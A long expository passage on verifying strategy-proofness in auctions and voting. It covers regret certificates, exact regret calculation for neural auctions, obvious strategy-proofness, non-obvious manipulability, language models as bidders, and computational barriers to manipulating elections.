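A designer who can't prove that her rules are strategy-proof may still be able to compute an upper bound on regret, called a certificate. The certificate covers even deviations nobody tried, whereas a pretest gives only a lower bound. If a pretest finds a gain of $900 and the certificate is $1,900, the true regret is between the two. A participant who spends $5,000 on a better search for one auction will then lose money, however good the search is. Small gains can still add up, since $1 a round is worth $17,520 a year in a market that clears every half hour.

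Bosshard, Bünz and colleagues (2018), in *Computing Bayes-Nash Equilibria in Combinatorial Auctions with Verification*, give an extreme example of how a lower bound on regret can mislead. If a simulation lets bidders bid only zero, they have no alternative, so measured regret is zero. They call this false precision and avoid it by searching for strategies and checking them in separate steps.

### Filling the gaps between tested values

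Their program takes the auction rules and the distribution of bidders' values as input. It starts from truthful bidding and repeatedly moves each bidder's strategy part of the way towards a best response. When bidders seem to have little left to gain, it rounds the strategies so that a bidder makes the same bid for every value within a small interval. It then computes a bound on regret for each interval.

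The bound comes from the shape of a graph with a bidder's value on the horizontal axis and her expected gain on the vertical axis. In the first-price auction where Ana's two rivals bid two-thirds of values spread evenly between $0 and $60, each fixed bid by Ana gives a straight line, because an extra dollar of value adds a dollar times her chance of winning. Her best possible gain at each value is the height of the highest line there. The top edge of a set of straight lines is convex, which means that a straight line joining any two points on it never passes below it.

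Suppose Ana bids $24 for every value from $36 up to $42. The designer calculates Ana's best possible gain at $36 and at $42 and joins the two points.

| Ana's value | Gain from bidding $24 | Best possible gain | Height of the joining line |
|---|---|---|---|
| $36 | $4.32 | $4.32 | $4.32 |
| $39 | $5.40 | $5.49 | $5.59 |
| $42 | $6.48 | $6.86 | $6.86 |

The joining line and Ana's actual gain are both straight, so the distance between them is largest at one end of the interval. Here it is 38 cents, at $42, so her regret cannot exceed 38 cents at any value in between. In general,

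regret ≤ the largest difference, over all intervals and both ends of each, between the best possible gain at that end and the gain there from the interval's bid

Ana bids $24 when her value is $36 and $28 when it is $42. A tester who measured regret only at those values would find none. But at $41.99 she still bids $24, and her regret is almost 38 cents. Over her whole range of values, the bound on her regret is 56 cents with $6 intervals and about 15 cents with $3 intervals. For a bidder who values several bundles, the program uses boxes instead of intervals and checks every corner.

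The proof doesn't depend on how the auction chooses winners or sets payments, so it also applies to unusual rules. It requires that each bidder's payoff is her value minus her payment, which excludes bidders who dislike risk. Values must also have an upper limit and be independent. If they are correlated, Ana can infer something about her rivals' bids from her own value, and the graph for a fixed bid may no longer be a straight line.

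#### Sizes and running times

Bosshard and colleagues first tested 16 versions of an auction with two items and three bidders. Two of the bidders want one item each, and the third wants both. A single item is worth at most 1, and the median run reduced regret to 0.00001 in 107 seconds. In half of the versions, values were correlated, so they could only estimate regret.

Their larger auction had six bidders and eight items, and each bidder wanted either of two bundles. They tested first-price payments and a rule called VCG-nearest, which keeps payments close to those of VCG but high enough that no group of bidders would have paid the seller more.

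| Payment rule | Bound on regret | Computing time in core-hours |
|---|---|---|
| First-price | 0.0097 | 3.2 |
| First-price | 0.0019 | 198 |
| VCG-nearest | 0.0091 | 158 |
| VCG-nearest | 0.0019 | 3,921 |

If the smaller bidders' bundles are worth up to $1 million each, a bound of 0.0019 equals $1,900. Tightening the bound about fivefold took 62 times as much computing under first-price payments and 25 times as much under VCG-nearest payments.

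The strategies for VCG-nearest included one that a designer might not have guessed. When one of a large bidder's two bundles was worth much more than the other, the bidder bid above its value for the less valuable one. The bidder was unlikely to win that bundle, and the inflated bid could shift some of the bidder's payment to the other winners.

#### What the search can still miss

The convexity argument covers every value Ana might have, but not every bid she might make. At each tested value, the program searches locally for her best bid and estimates her payoff from random samples. Pieroth and Sandholm (2024) object in *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions* that the bound omits the errors from both steps. If the local search misses the best bid, the bound may be too low.

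The rounding fault in Ana's second-price auction, which pays $5 for winning bids between $37.20 and $37.30, shows how this could happen. Suppose the designer tests truthful bidding at values $6 apart. From each truthful bid, the search tries bids $6 higher and lower, then $3, then $1.50, and so on. It never tries a bid in the range that pays $5, so the computed bound leaves that payment out. A much finer set of values would probably expose this fault, because some of them would lie next to that range, but it might not expose a fault that required unusual bids on several items at once.

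In eight auctions with independent values, Bosshard and colleagues compared their upper bound with a simple estimate based only on the tested values. As they increased the number of tested values, the estimate hardly changed, while the upper bound fell until the two matched at 8,192 tested values. This is good evidence that the estimate missed little regret between tested values. Both calculations relied on the local search, so their agreement isn't evidence that the search found the best bids.

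They also let bidders bid only on bundles they want. The model therefore excludes strategies that include bids on unwanted bundles, however finely the designer divides the values.

### Auctions with several rounds

Sequential auctions are harder to certify because bidders learn from earlier rounds. Thoma, Bosshard and Seuken (2023), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Sequential Auctions with Verification*, cite the Swiss sale of 3G mobile licences in 2000 as a warning. The sale raised a fraction of the expected revenue, partly because nobody had anticipated the equilibrium.

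They extend the interval method by tracking what everybody knows. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each make one of ten possible bids in the first round, depending on which $6 interval their value is in. If the auctioneer announces the winning bid and we ignore ties, the losers' values have one of ten possible ceilings. The program can therefore solve a limited number of second-round auctions and work backwards to the first round.

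A participant who deviates may bid an amount nobody was supposed to bid, and the others must then guess her value. Thoma and colleagues choose a rule for these guesses, so their bound applies to participants who use the same rule. They prove an upper bound that covers every value and every history of the auction, and their program approximates it. The program reproduced known equilibria in several settings, and they also applied it to a new auction with several rounds and bundles.

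### Bounds from samples of values

*Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik, 2019) gives an upper bound on the gain from lying when a designer has samples of participants' values but doesn't know the distribution they come from. The method is to calculate the average gain from each false report on a grid, assuming everyone else reports truthfully, and then add an allowance for what the samples and the grid could have missed.

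It measures how far an auction is from being strategy-proof, which is not always what the designer needs. In the first-price auction, if Ana's value is $60 and her rivals bid their full values, she gains nothing by bidding $60 but gains $8.89 on average by bidding $40. Yet if everybody bids two-thirds of their value, nobody has any regret.

Pieroth and Sandholm extend the method to strategies other than truthful bidding. The designer supplies samples of values with either the strategies or the observed bids. With payoffs measured on a scale from −1 to 1 and independent values, the bound is

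regret ≤ largest average gain found on the grid + sampling error + grid error

sampling error = 4√((2d/N) ln(eN/d)) + 2√((2/N) ln(2n/δ))

grid error = 3D(w) + D(Lw), where D(x) = (1 − v(x)/N)Kx + 2v(x)/N

The terms are:

- N is the number of samples and n the number of bidders.
- δ sets the risk of error. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − 3δ.
- d, the pseudo-dimension, measures how complicated the relation between rivals' bids and a bidder's payoff can be. A larger d requires more samples.
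- w is the spacing of the grid of values and bids.
- L is the steepest rate at which a bidder's bid changes with her value.
- K is the steepest rate at which her payoff changes, apart from sudden jumps.
- v(x) is the largest number of samples in which her payoff jumps within a distance x of the same point.

The grid error is complicated because Ana's payoff in each sample jumps at the bid where she overtakes her strongest rival. If these jumps are well spread out, or dispersed, moving her bid to the nearest grid point changes the result in only a few samples. If many rivals bid the same amount, a tiny change in her bid can change the result in a large share of samples, and a grid could miss most of the gain.

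Pieroth and Sandholm therefore require bids to rise smoothly with value, neither too steeply nor too slowly. Bidders with a budget limit may bid that limit over a range of values, which violates this condition. The interval strategies that Bosshard and colleagues certify also violate it.

The allowance for error can be very large. Suppose there are three bidders with values up to $60, δ is 0.01, d is 2, and the grid is very fine. With Pieroth and Sandholm's formula for jumps in a first-price auction, a million samples give an allowance of about $20. That is as much as Ana could expect to earn at the highest possible value, so the bound is useless. A hundred million samples reduce the allowance to about $2.30. The actual error would usually be much smaller, but the formula has to hold in unfavourable cases.

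In return, the formula accounts for every approximation in the designer's code. Ana's rounding fault would make her payoff jump at $37.20 in every sample where she wins at that price, so v(x) would be large and the designer would get a weak bound instead of false reassurance. The designer would lose this protection if she copied v(x) from a textbook second-price auction instead of deriving it from her own code.

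Combinatorial auctions are a bigger problem. Eight items form 255 bundles, so a grid with only ten prices per bundle contains 10^255 possible bids. Pieroth and Sandholm acknowledge that their bounds worsen exponentially with the number of items, and they leave applying the method to computed strategies in realistic auctions for future work.

#### Correlated values

Pieroth and Sandholm also cover correlated values, with a weaker guarantee. They group samples in which a bidder has similar values and add a penalty for how much her rivals' likely values differ within each group. This bounds her average gain over all her possible values, so a large gain at a rare value could go unnoticed. For instance, a $5 gain at one value in 600 would raise the average by less than a cent.

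Balcan and colleagues originally claimed a result for correlated values too. They retracted it after Pieroth and Sandholm pointed out an error in the proof, which did not account for a bidder choosing her strategy based on her own value.

### Exact regret in a learned auction

RegretNet's gradient search is local, so it can miss profitable lies. *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (Curry, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) replaces the search with a calculation that finds the most profitable lie. The calculation fixes every bidder's true value and lets one bidder make any bid in the allowed range while the others report truthfully.

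The calculation relies on the fact that each unit in the network outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. If the designer knew which units were passing on their input, the network would reduce to linear equations. Curry and colleagues therefore give each unit a yes-or-no variable for whether it passes on its input, and use an integer-programming solver to find the bid with the highest payoff. With 256 units there are up to 2^256 combinations, but the solver can discard large groups of them by showing that none could beat the best bid found so far.

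To make this possible, they had to replace two smooth functions in RegretNet with versions made of straight segments. RegretNet also sets each payment as a share of the bidder's reported value for what she wins, which multiplies variables together and slows the solver. They kept this rule in one version, and in another they replaced it with a training penalty that discourages overcharging. The results below are for the second version, with each item worth between 0 and 1. For the two-bidder, two-item auction, they are for the first bidder.

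| Auction | Average regret found by gradient search | Average exact regret | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bidder, 2 items | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.03 seconds |
| 2 bidders, 2 items | 0.006 | 0.011 | 5.5 seconds |
| 3 bidders, 2 items | not reported | 0.021 | 5.0 seconds |
| 3 bidders, 3 items | not reported | 0.024 | 72 seconds |
| 2 bidders, 3 items | not reported | 0.034 | 161 seconds |

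With two bidders and two items, gradient search found only about half of the true regret. Curry and colleagues averaged the two regret figures over different random sets of values, but each average used at least 1,000 sets, so chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Each calculation covers one bidder and one set of true values. A thousand sets in the slowest auction would take about 45 hours per bidder on the desktop processor used. The average regret can also hide bad cases, since a few sets of values had regrets of about 0.1.

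If regret is below some limit in all of 1,000 randomly drawn sets of values, the designer can be 95 per cent confident, by the rule of three, that regret exceeds the limit in at most about 0.3 per cent of all sets. The rule is more useful here than for bids, because participants cannot choose their true values, but it still depends on drawing the values from the right distribution.

### Learned auctions that are exactly strategy-proof

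*Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (Guo, Liu and Conitzer, 2026) studies single-item auctions in which a small neural network chooses the winner. An integer program searches all possible combinations of bids at once for a winning bid that would lose if the bidder raised it. If it finds none for any bidder, the allocation is monotone, and threshold prices make the auction exactly strategy-proof.

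When the program finds a violation, Guo and colleagues use it as a training example. If retraining fails, they repair the auction after the bids arrive. The solver finds the highest bid at which the winner would have lost, and she keeps the win only if her bid exceeds it.

The repair makes the auction strategy-proof but may leave the item unsold. The earlier rule discards any bid more than twice the next highest, so every bid above $60 loses against a rival bid of $30. The repaired threshold is therefore the highest bid allowed, and the bidder almost never wins.

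In their experiments, however, the loss of revenue was small. They compared average revenue with a ceiling that no auction of this type can exceed.

| Shortfall from the revenue ceiling | 2 bidders | 3 bidders | 5 bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues' method | 0.26% | 0.36% | 0.87% |
| A strategy-proof version of RegretNet | 2.7% | 3.6% | 2.8% |
| Second-price auction with the best minimum price | 4.2% | 3.9% | 2.4% |

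The solver can handle only very small networks. For each of two distributions built to be difficult, 100 fresh training attempts took hundreds of hours in total, and the auctions that passed the check earned much less than those that were repaired or trained on violations.

Guo and colleagues also suggest checking an existing mechanism by training a small network to imitate it and then verifying the network. This is risky because the proof applies only to the network. In their experiments, the rule they imitated was rarely strategy-proof, but the network often was because it smoothed over small violations. A network trained on Ana's auction could also smooth over the ten-cent window. The method is sound if the designer runs the verified network as the auction, but not if she keeps the original code.

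### What each certificate covers

These bounds all apply to one participant deviating alone, within the modelled rules. They differ in what they assume about the other participants and in which bids and values they cover.

| Method | What the others do | Bids covered | The deviator's values covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosshard and colleagues | Follow the computed strategies | All modelled bids, if the local search finds the best one | All |
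| Pieroth and Sandholm, independent values | Follow the given strategies | All modelled bids | All, with a chosen probability |
| Pieroth and Sandholm, correlated values | Follow the given strategies | All modelled bids | Only the average, with a chosen probability |
| Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik | Report truthfully | All modelled reports | All, with a chosen probability |
| Curry and colleagues | Make one fixed set of reports | All bids in the allowed range | One at a time |
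| Guo and colleagues | Make any reports | All bids in the allowed range | All |

A certificate for a computed equilibrium may not hold if participants play something else. Suppose Ana's rivals in the first-price auction bid half their values instead of two-thirds, so their bids never exceed $30. If Ana's value is $60, she would gain $20 with her equilibrium bid of $40, but $30 by bidding just over $30. Her regret is $10, even though the certificate was correct for the equilibrium.

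Participants may have no particular reason to play the equilibrium the program found. Bosshard and colleagues start searching from truthful bidding because they expect this to lead to a likely equilibrium, but they note that other starting points could lead to different ones. A designer could certify several equilibria and compare their outcomes, though this would not cover participants who are still learning or have misjudged their rivals.

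She could also make a mistake in the mathematics. The retraction by Balcan and colleagues is one example. Bosshard and colleagues found another when their computed strategies disagreed with a published equilibrium formula, whose authors then corrected it. A proof assistant, software that checks every step of a formal proof, could catch such errors. The designer would still have to check that the theorem's assumptions fit her market and that the auction software follows the rules in the proof.

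## Guarantees designed for participants with limited reasoning

Strategy-proof rules make truthful reporting safe, but participants may not realise it. In laboratory second-price auctions, many people bid more than the item is worth to them. Theorists have studied guarantees that take this limited reasoning into account. Obvious strategy-proofness requires that participants can easily see that truthful reporting is safe. Non-obvious manipulability allows lies that benefit the liar, provided that a simple comparison of best and worst cases does not reveal the benefit. A proposal from voting theory relies on beneficial lies being too hard to compute.

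As participants become more capable, obvious strategy-proofness still holds, because it implies ordinary strategy-proofness. Non-obvious manipulability and computational hardness offer less protection, because they depend on participants failing to find a profitable lie that exists.

### When truthful play is obviously best

Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, compares truthful play with each deviation at the first decision where the two part. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if, for every participant and every deviation,

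worst outcome of truthful play from that point ≥ best outcome of the deviation from that point

Li gives the example of a bidder who values an item at $10 in a sealed second-price auction. Bidding $10 and bidding $11 first differ when she submits her bid. At that point, a bid of $11 might win at a price of $3 and gain her $7, while a bid of $10 might lose and gain her nothing. The auction therefore fails the test, although it is strategy-proof. Any rival bids that let $11 win at $3 would also let $10 win at $3, but the bidder sees this only if she considers the possible rival bids case by case.

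Her choice is simpler in an ascending clock auction. The price rises, bidders leave when they like, and the last one left wins at the price where the second-to-last dropped out. If she leaves at $6, she gets nothing, which is also the worst she can get by staying and planning to leave at $10. Above $10, staying can't get her anything better than the nothing she gets by leaving, so truthful play passes the test at every price.

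Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when a participant who cannot reason case by case could recognise it as dominant. Such a participant knows the possible outcomes of each bid, but not how two bids would compare in any given case.

In a clock auction, the worst outcome of truthful play is at least as good as the best outcome of a deviation, so a superhuman bidder gains nothing by searching for a better strategy, whatever her rivals do. She doesn't need the clock either, because she can easily work through the cases for the sealed-bid auction.

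### Bidders who doubt the auctioneer

A second theorem in the same paper may matter even to superhuman bidders. Suppose Ana bids $40 in a sealed second-price auction and Ben bids $30. A dishonest auctioneer could look at the bids, invent a rival bid of $39 and charge Ana $39. Ana sees only her own bid and the price, so she cannot detect the fraud. If she expects it, she is effectively in a first-price auction and should bid less than $40. Better search then gives her an advantage again, because she gains by working out how the auctioneer cheats.

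In a clock auction, the auctioneer could also invent a rival and let the price rise after Ben leaves. But she would have to decide how high to let it rise without knowing when Ana will leave. Whatever the auctioneer decides, Ana cannot do better than to stay until the price reaches $40.

Li proves a general version of this result. Suppose the designer can make each participant only those promises that the participant could catch her breaking. She can then implement an outcome, with each participant's strategy optimal whatever the others do, exactly when that outcome has an obviously strategy-proof mechanism. Li says this could matter in spectrum auctions, because bidders may find it difficult and costly to check the output of the auctioneer's algorithm.

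### Why people do better with a clock

Li tested the theory on three pairs of mechanisms. Both mechanisms in each pair were strategy-proof and gave the same outcomes under truthful play, but only one was obviously strategy-proof. In all three pairs, people played the dominant strategy significantly more often under the obviously strategy-proof mechanism, and the difference persisted after five rounds with feedback.

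However, a clock auction changes several things at once. Bidders watch the price rise, decide live and usually see rivals leave. Experimenters in Berlin later repeated Li's auctions and added versions that separated these features. In one version, the passive clock, people submit sealed bids and then watch a rising clock determine the outcome. This format is not obviously strategy-proof, because bidders commit themselves before the clock starts. Yet it removed about half of the difference in errors between the sealed-bid and full clock auctions, as *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) also reports. Letting bidders decide live, which obvious strategy-proofness requires, removed only another 12 per cent, an effect that could be due to chance. Seeing rivals leave accounted for the remaining 40 per cent or so.

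These figures exclude the first three rounds, in which the obviously strategy-proof versions did clearly better. Participants' familiarity with rising prices may explain some of that difference. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* attributes the effect of the passive clock to comparisons between neighbouring bids, which a rising price encourages.

Li's theorems hold regardless of why people bid better in clock auctions. But the Berlin results suggest that a designer could get much of the benefit for human bidders by running a sealed-bid auction and displaying it as a clock.

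### How far ahead a participant has to plan

Some obviously dominant strategies are very hard to find. Pycia and Troyan (2023), in *A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design*, give the example of chess. If White can force a win, any winning strategy is obviously dominant, because its worst outcome is a win and no deviation can do better. The definition of obvious dominance assumes that a participant can plan all of her own future moves.

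Pycia and Troyan therefore grade mechanisms by planning horizon, the number of her own future moves that a participant has to plan.

| Moves she has to plan | Name of the standard | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All future moves | Obviously strategy-proof | Chess, if White can force a win |
| Her next move | One-step simple | Ascending clock auction |
| None | Strongly obviously strategy-proof | Posted price |

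In the clock auction, the bidder with a value of $10 can stay at $6 and plan to leave at the next price. That plan cannot lose her money, so staying is at least as good as leaving. If she couldn't plan even her next move, she couldn't rule out a loss, because she might still be in the auction when the price passed $10. With a posted price, she only has to decide whether to buy.

When participants can plan fewer moves ahead, the designer generally has fewer outcomes to choose from. In a single-item auction, however, designing for participants who plan only their next move, rather than all their future moves, does not reduce her options, because clock auctions can achieve every obviously strategy-proof outcome. If participants cannot plan at all, she can use only mechanisms in which each participant chooses at most once, for example from a list of priced options.

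Suppose a seller offers an item at $20 to Ben and then, if he refuses, to Cleo. If their values are spread evenly between $0 and $60, the buyer's value averages $35.56, counting zero when nobody buys, and no other single price gives a higher average. An auction that always sells to the bidder with the higher value averages $40.

The planning horizon matters most when some participants can plan much further ahead than others. Rules like those of chess can be obviously strategy-proof and still give an advantage to participants who search better, because only strong planners find the dominant strategy.

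#### What obviousness costs

Many strategy-proof rules have no obviously strategy-proof version. One is top trading cycles, in which people who each own a house trade houses according to their preferences. Li proves that no obviously strategy-proof mechanism can implement this rule with three or more participants.

Another case is an auction of several items to bidders who value a bundle at the sum of its items' values. Selling each item in a separate sealed second-price auction is strategy-proof and gives each item to the bidder who values it most. But no obviously strategy-proof mechanism always achieves the highest total value, according to earlier work cited in *On the Power of Randomization for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2025).

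Nagel and Saitto (2025), in *As-If Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, add the practical problem that a clock auction requires all bidders to be present at once. Online auction sites such as eBay let people bid when it suits them. eBay shows earlier losing bids and hides only the highest. Experiments in other settings suggest that such openness can help people play well, but the auction is no longer strategy-proof, because a rival can base his bid on what he sees.

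Nagel and Saitto show that truthful bidding on such a site is still best if each rival's behaviour depends only on his own value. If everyone bids truthfully, nobody gains by deviating. The guarantee is weaker against capable rivals, who could react to the bids they see. A bidder would then have a reason to study their behaviour, which she doesn't have in a sealed second-price auction.

### Bidders that are language models

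If obviousness matters only to participants with limited reasoning, it should help weak language models more than strong ones. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had five models bid in groups of three, each against copies of itself. The table gives average errors in auctions where bidders' values were correlated, as a percentage of the average truthful bid. The researchers reconstructed the human figures from published summaries of earlier experiments.

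| | Sealed second-price auction | Ascending clock auction |
|---|---|---|
| People | 9.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.7% | 0.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.0% | 1.3%, with rivals' exits hidden |
| GPT-5-mini | 1.4% | no bids recorded |
| Llama-3-8B | 53.1% | too few bids |

GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini erred about as much as people in sealed-bid auctions, and less in clock auctions. GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before answering, was nearly perfect with sealed bids. In the clock auction, it immediately output the dominant strategy and never completed the individual decisions. These results fit the prediction, but the clock figures come from far fewer bids (106 for GPT-4o, versus 291 sealed bids), and the strongest and weakest models have no usable clock results.

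Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) found a similar pattern in *Engineering Simplicity*. They belong to the same research group and tested some of the same models, so this is not independent confirmation. They deliberately chose models that still made mistakes. When an item was worth up to $49 to the bidder, Google's Gemma 3 27B bid an average of $5.30 too little in sealed-bid auctions and $0.30 too little in clock auctions. For GPT-4o, the gap fell from $3.30 to $0.50. Bidders in the clock auctions could not see when rivals dropped out, so information about rivals cannot explain the improvement.

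Before each sealed bid, the models wrote a short plan. The most common one was to "bid just below my value to keep a profit margin", which makes sense in a first-price auction but not in a second-price one. Zhu and colleagues tried to correct such mistakes by changing the instructions:

- When they explained that a bid determines whether the bidder wins and not what she pays, the average error fell from $3.20 to $1.95.
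- When they spelled out what happens after a winning and a losing bid, the average error fell from $3.20 to $1.29.
- When they asked the models to think about what rivals would bid, the average error rose from $3.16 to $3.93.

The two improvements are only borderline after accounting for the fact that the researchers tested 20 changes. The explanations also had little effect on the plans. None of the 600 plans written after the first explanation repeated its point, so a designer could not have detected the improvement by reading the plans.

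All of these models came out in 2024 or 2025. Zhu and colleagues say that more capable models already bid close to truthfully, which leaves little for a simpler format to improve.

Models from the same company can also differ sharply. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), two of Meta's Llama models faced the same strategy-proof rule 30 times each, with an item worth 90. One made a truthful winning bid every time. The other did so only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), models were almost perfectly truthful when participants chose in a random order, but some outcomes under more complicated matching rules were less efficient than theory predicts.

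A designer who pretests market rules with weak language models could mistake the models' errors for a property of the rules. In a second-price auction, the models' low bids would reduce the simulated revenue, although capable bidders would bid their full values. The low bids would not represent human bidders well either, who mostly bid too much.

### Lies that are not obvious

Troyan and Morrill proposed non-obvious manipulability in 2020 for participants who consider only the best and worst that could happen. Archbold, de Keijzer and Ventre (2022), in *Non-Obvious Manipulability for Single-Parameter Agents and Bilateral Trade*, set out the definition. For every participant and every false report, both of these must hold:

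best case of the truth ≥ best case of the false report

worst case of the truth ≥ worst case of the false report

The best and worst cases cover everything the other participants might report. A first-price auction fails because Ana gains nothing, even in the best case, if she bids her full value of $40, but could gain $9 if she bids $31. Every strategy-proof mechanism passes, and so do some that are not strategy-proof.

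#### A sale of two units

A uniform-price auction sells several identical units at one price, the highest losing bid. Suppose an auctioneer has two units. Ana values her first unit at $10 and a second at $9, while Ben wants only one unit and values it at $8. If both bid truthfully, Ana wins both units at $8 each and gains $2 + $1 = $3.

If Ana bids $10 for one unit and nothing for a second, she and Ben win one unit each. No bid loses, so the price is zero and Ana gains $10. Economists call this demand reduction. The auctioneer's revenue falls from $16 to zero, and the total value of the allocation falls from $19 to $18.

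Now suppose that the rules let every bidder bid for both units and that Ana doesn't know what Ben wants.

| Ana's gain | Bids truthfully | Bids for one unit |
|---|---|---|
| Best case: Ben bids nothing | $19 | $10 |
| Worst case: Ben outbids her on both units | $0 | $0 |
| Actual case: Ben bids $8 for one unit | $3 | $10 |

Demand reduction does no better than truthful bidding in either the best or the worst case, so it is not an obvious manipulation. No other false bid is one either, because no bid can gain Ana more than $19, and whatever she bids, Ben could bid high enough to leave her with no gain.

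A capable bidder considers the cases in between. If Ana expects Ben to bid for one unit, she can try all 66 pairs of whole-dollar bids up to $10 in her head or on a computer. She doesn't need to know Ben's exact value. If it is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $10, her average gain is $9.10 if she bids truthfully and $10 if she bids for one unit.

Knowing more about other bidders can make the manipulation obvious under the same rules. If Ana is certain that Ben will bid for only one unit, her worst case is $1 from bidding truthfully and $10 from bidding for one unit. She can now rule out the case that made demand reduction look unattractive.

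Non-obvious manipulability also puts no limit on regret. Ana's regret is $7 here, and it would be $7 million if every value were a million times larger. A pretest is useful for such rules because artificial bidders could find demand reduction with very little search.

#### The case for allowing such lies

Evidence about how people behave gives the standard some support. Governments sell bonds through versions of the uniform-price auction, and Archbold and colleagues cite research that found little evidence of cheating by bidders. By contrast, there is evidence that bidders offer less than the item is worth to them in auctions where winners pay what they bid, and that families misreport their preferences under a school-choice rule known to be manipulable.

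Demand reduction is hard to detect from bids alone. A bidder who hides her wish for a second unit submits the same bids as one who never wanted it. Past human behaviour is also weak evidence of how bidders with better tools will act, because a person who would miss the manipulation can ask an AI system to look for it.

The stronger argument for non-obvious manipulability is that it permits much better outcomes than strategy-proofness. *Non-Obvious Manipulability in Additively Separable and Fractional Hedonic Games* (Ferraioli, Fomenko and Varricchio, 2026) studies how to divide people into groups when each person scores the others. It cites a proof that no strategy-proof rule can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best total score. But if scores can be any number, no rule that maximises the total score is obviously manipulable.

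Suppose Ana scores Ben at −2, and Ben scores Ana at 3. The total is 1, so the rule puts them together and Ana gets −2. If she exaggerates and reports −4, the total becomes −1, so the rule separates them and she gets 0.

This lie is not obvious by the formal definition, because Ana's best and worst cases are the same whatever she reports. Her best case is 0, and her worst is −2, since Ben might report a score high enough to keep them together. Yet a person who dislikes a colleague could easily think of exaggerating without a computer's help. The rule passes only because Ana must allow for any score Ben might report, however extreme.

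If scores must lie between −3 and 3, the result can depend on how the rule breaks ties. Ana can report −3, which guarantees that the total is at most zero. If the rule separates people when the total is zero, her worst case improves to 0 and the lie is obvious. If it puts them together, her worst case is still −2. Ferraioli and colleagues prove that when scores come from a continuous range, there is always a way to break ties that makes the best rule pass, but there may not be one when only a few scores are permitted.

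Fomenko and Varricchio (2026), in *Non-obvious Manipulability in the Additively Separable Group Activity Selection Problem*, find a similar pattern when a designer also assigns groups to activities. Rules that maximise total value are never obviously manipulable when preferences and scores can be any number, but they may be when one of the two can be only 0 or 1.

In trade between one buyer and one seller, the weaker standard doesn't remove the conflict between incentives and efficiency. Troyan and Morrill proved that every mechanism is obviously manipulable if it makes all worthwhile trades, needs no subsidy and never leaves a truthful trader worse off. Archbold and colleagues show that no subsidy is necessary if traders care only about the worst case, but that if they look at the best case, no fixed limit on the subsidy is enough, even one that lets the designer pay the seller many times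 what the buyer pays.

### Voting rules that are hard to manipulate

In 1989, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proposed choosing voting rules under which a profitable false vote is hard to compute. They showed that one rule, second-order Copeland, is NP-hard to manipulate, meaning that finding such a vote is at least as hard as solving any NP-complete problem. Bartholdi and Orlin later proved the same for the single transferable vote, which Australia uses to elect its House of Representatives. Under this rule, voters rank the candidates, and the candidate with the fewest first places drops out in each round until somebody has a majority.

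A proof of NP-hardness doesn't show how common the hard cases are. Walsh (2009) investigated this question in *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* using a weighted form of the veto rule. Each voter vetoes one candidate, some voters' vetoes carry more weight than others', and the candidate with the lowest total weight of vetoes wins.

Suppose other voters have cast vetoes with a total weight of 10 against A, 12 against B and 20 against C. A group of allies wants C to win, and ties are broken in C's favor. The allies must add at least 10 to A's total and 8 to B's, which requires a combined weight of at least 18.

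- If the allies' weights are 8, 7, 6 and 5, they have 26 and can easily succeed by splitting it 13 and 13.
- If their weights add up to less than 18, they cannot succeed, and need no search to see it.
- If their weights are 9, 5, 3 and 1, they have exactly 18 and must find the one split that works, with 9 and 1 against A.
- If their weights are 7, 7, 2 and 2, they also have exactly 18, but no split works.

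The problem is hard only when there are many allies with finely varied weights and their total weight is barely enough. In a large election with independent random votes, the gaps between candidates vary so much that the allies' total is unlikely to be that close to what they need. Walsh argues, without a full proof, that hard cases become exponentially rare as the group grows.

He tested 10,000 elections with three candidates for each combination of settings. Even when the group was just large enough to have a realistic chance of changing the result, his program needed very little search to find a manipulation or prove that none existed. With m allies and n other voters, a simple curve fitted the results:

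chance that the allies can elect their candidate ≈ 1 − (2/3)e^(−m/√n)

With 100 other voters, the curve gives a 33 per cent chance with no allies, 75 per cent with ten and 91 per cent with twenty.

Walsh did find hard cases by constructing elections in which everyone else vetoed the allies' candidate and the allies had exactly twice the others' total weight. The allies then had to split their weight perfectly. But adding one random voter with a weight similar to theirs made the problem easy again.

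*Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?* (Walsh, 2010) reports results for the veto rule and the single transferable vote, using random votes, several kinds of correlated votes and some real voting records. Of many millions of elections, almost every one was easy to manipulate or easy to prove safe from manipulation. Even the worst case may be manageable. For one voter trying to manipulate a single transferable vote with m candidates, a published upper bound on the search is about 1.62^m steps, or about 15,500 steps for 20 candidates, which a computer can do almost instantly.

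Under the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a strategy-proof rule would usually have to let one voter decide everything. The best argument for rules that people rarely manage to manipulate is that they are clearly better than giving one voter that power.

However, voters' lack of knowledge probably protects such elections more than the difficulty of computing a manipulation does. Walsh's programs knew how everyone else had voted, while a voter in a secret ballot has to guess. Dey (2016) proves in *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* that partial information makes manipulation computationally intractable for many common rules, though again only in the worst case. A voter with a good forecast may not need an exact solution. If AI systems vote on behalf of their owners and others can predict their preferences, much of the protection disappears.

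Rules that depend on participants' limits can also be unfair when some participants are less limited than others. A bidder with capable software could understate her demand to lower the price while her rivals still bid truthfully, and a well-informed group of voters could manipulate an election in which everyone else votes honestly. Under a strategy-proof rule, participants don't need such software to protect themselves, because telling the truth is their best strategy.

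## What a strategy-proofness proof does not cover

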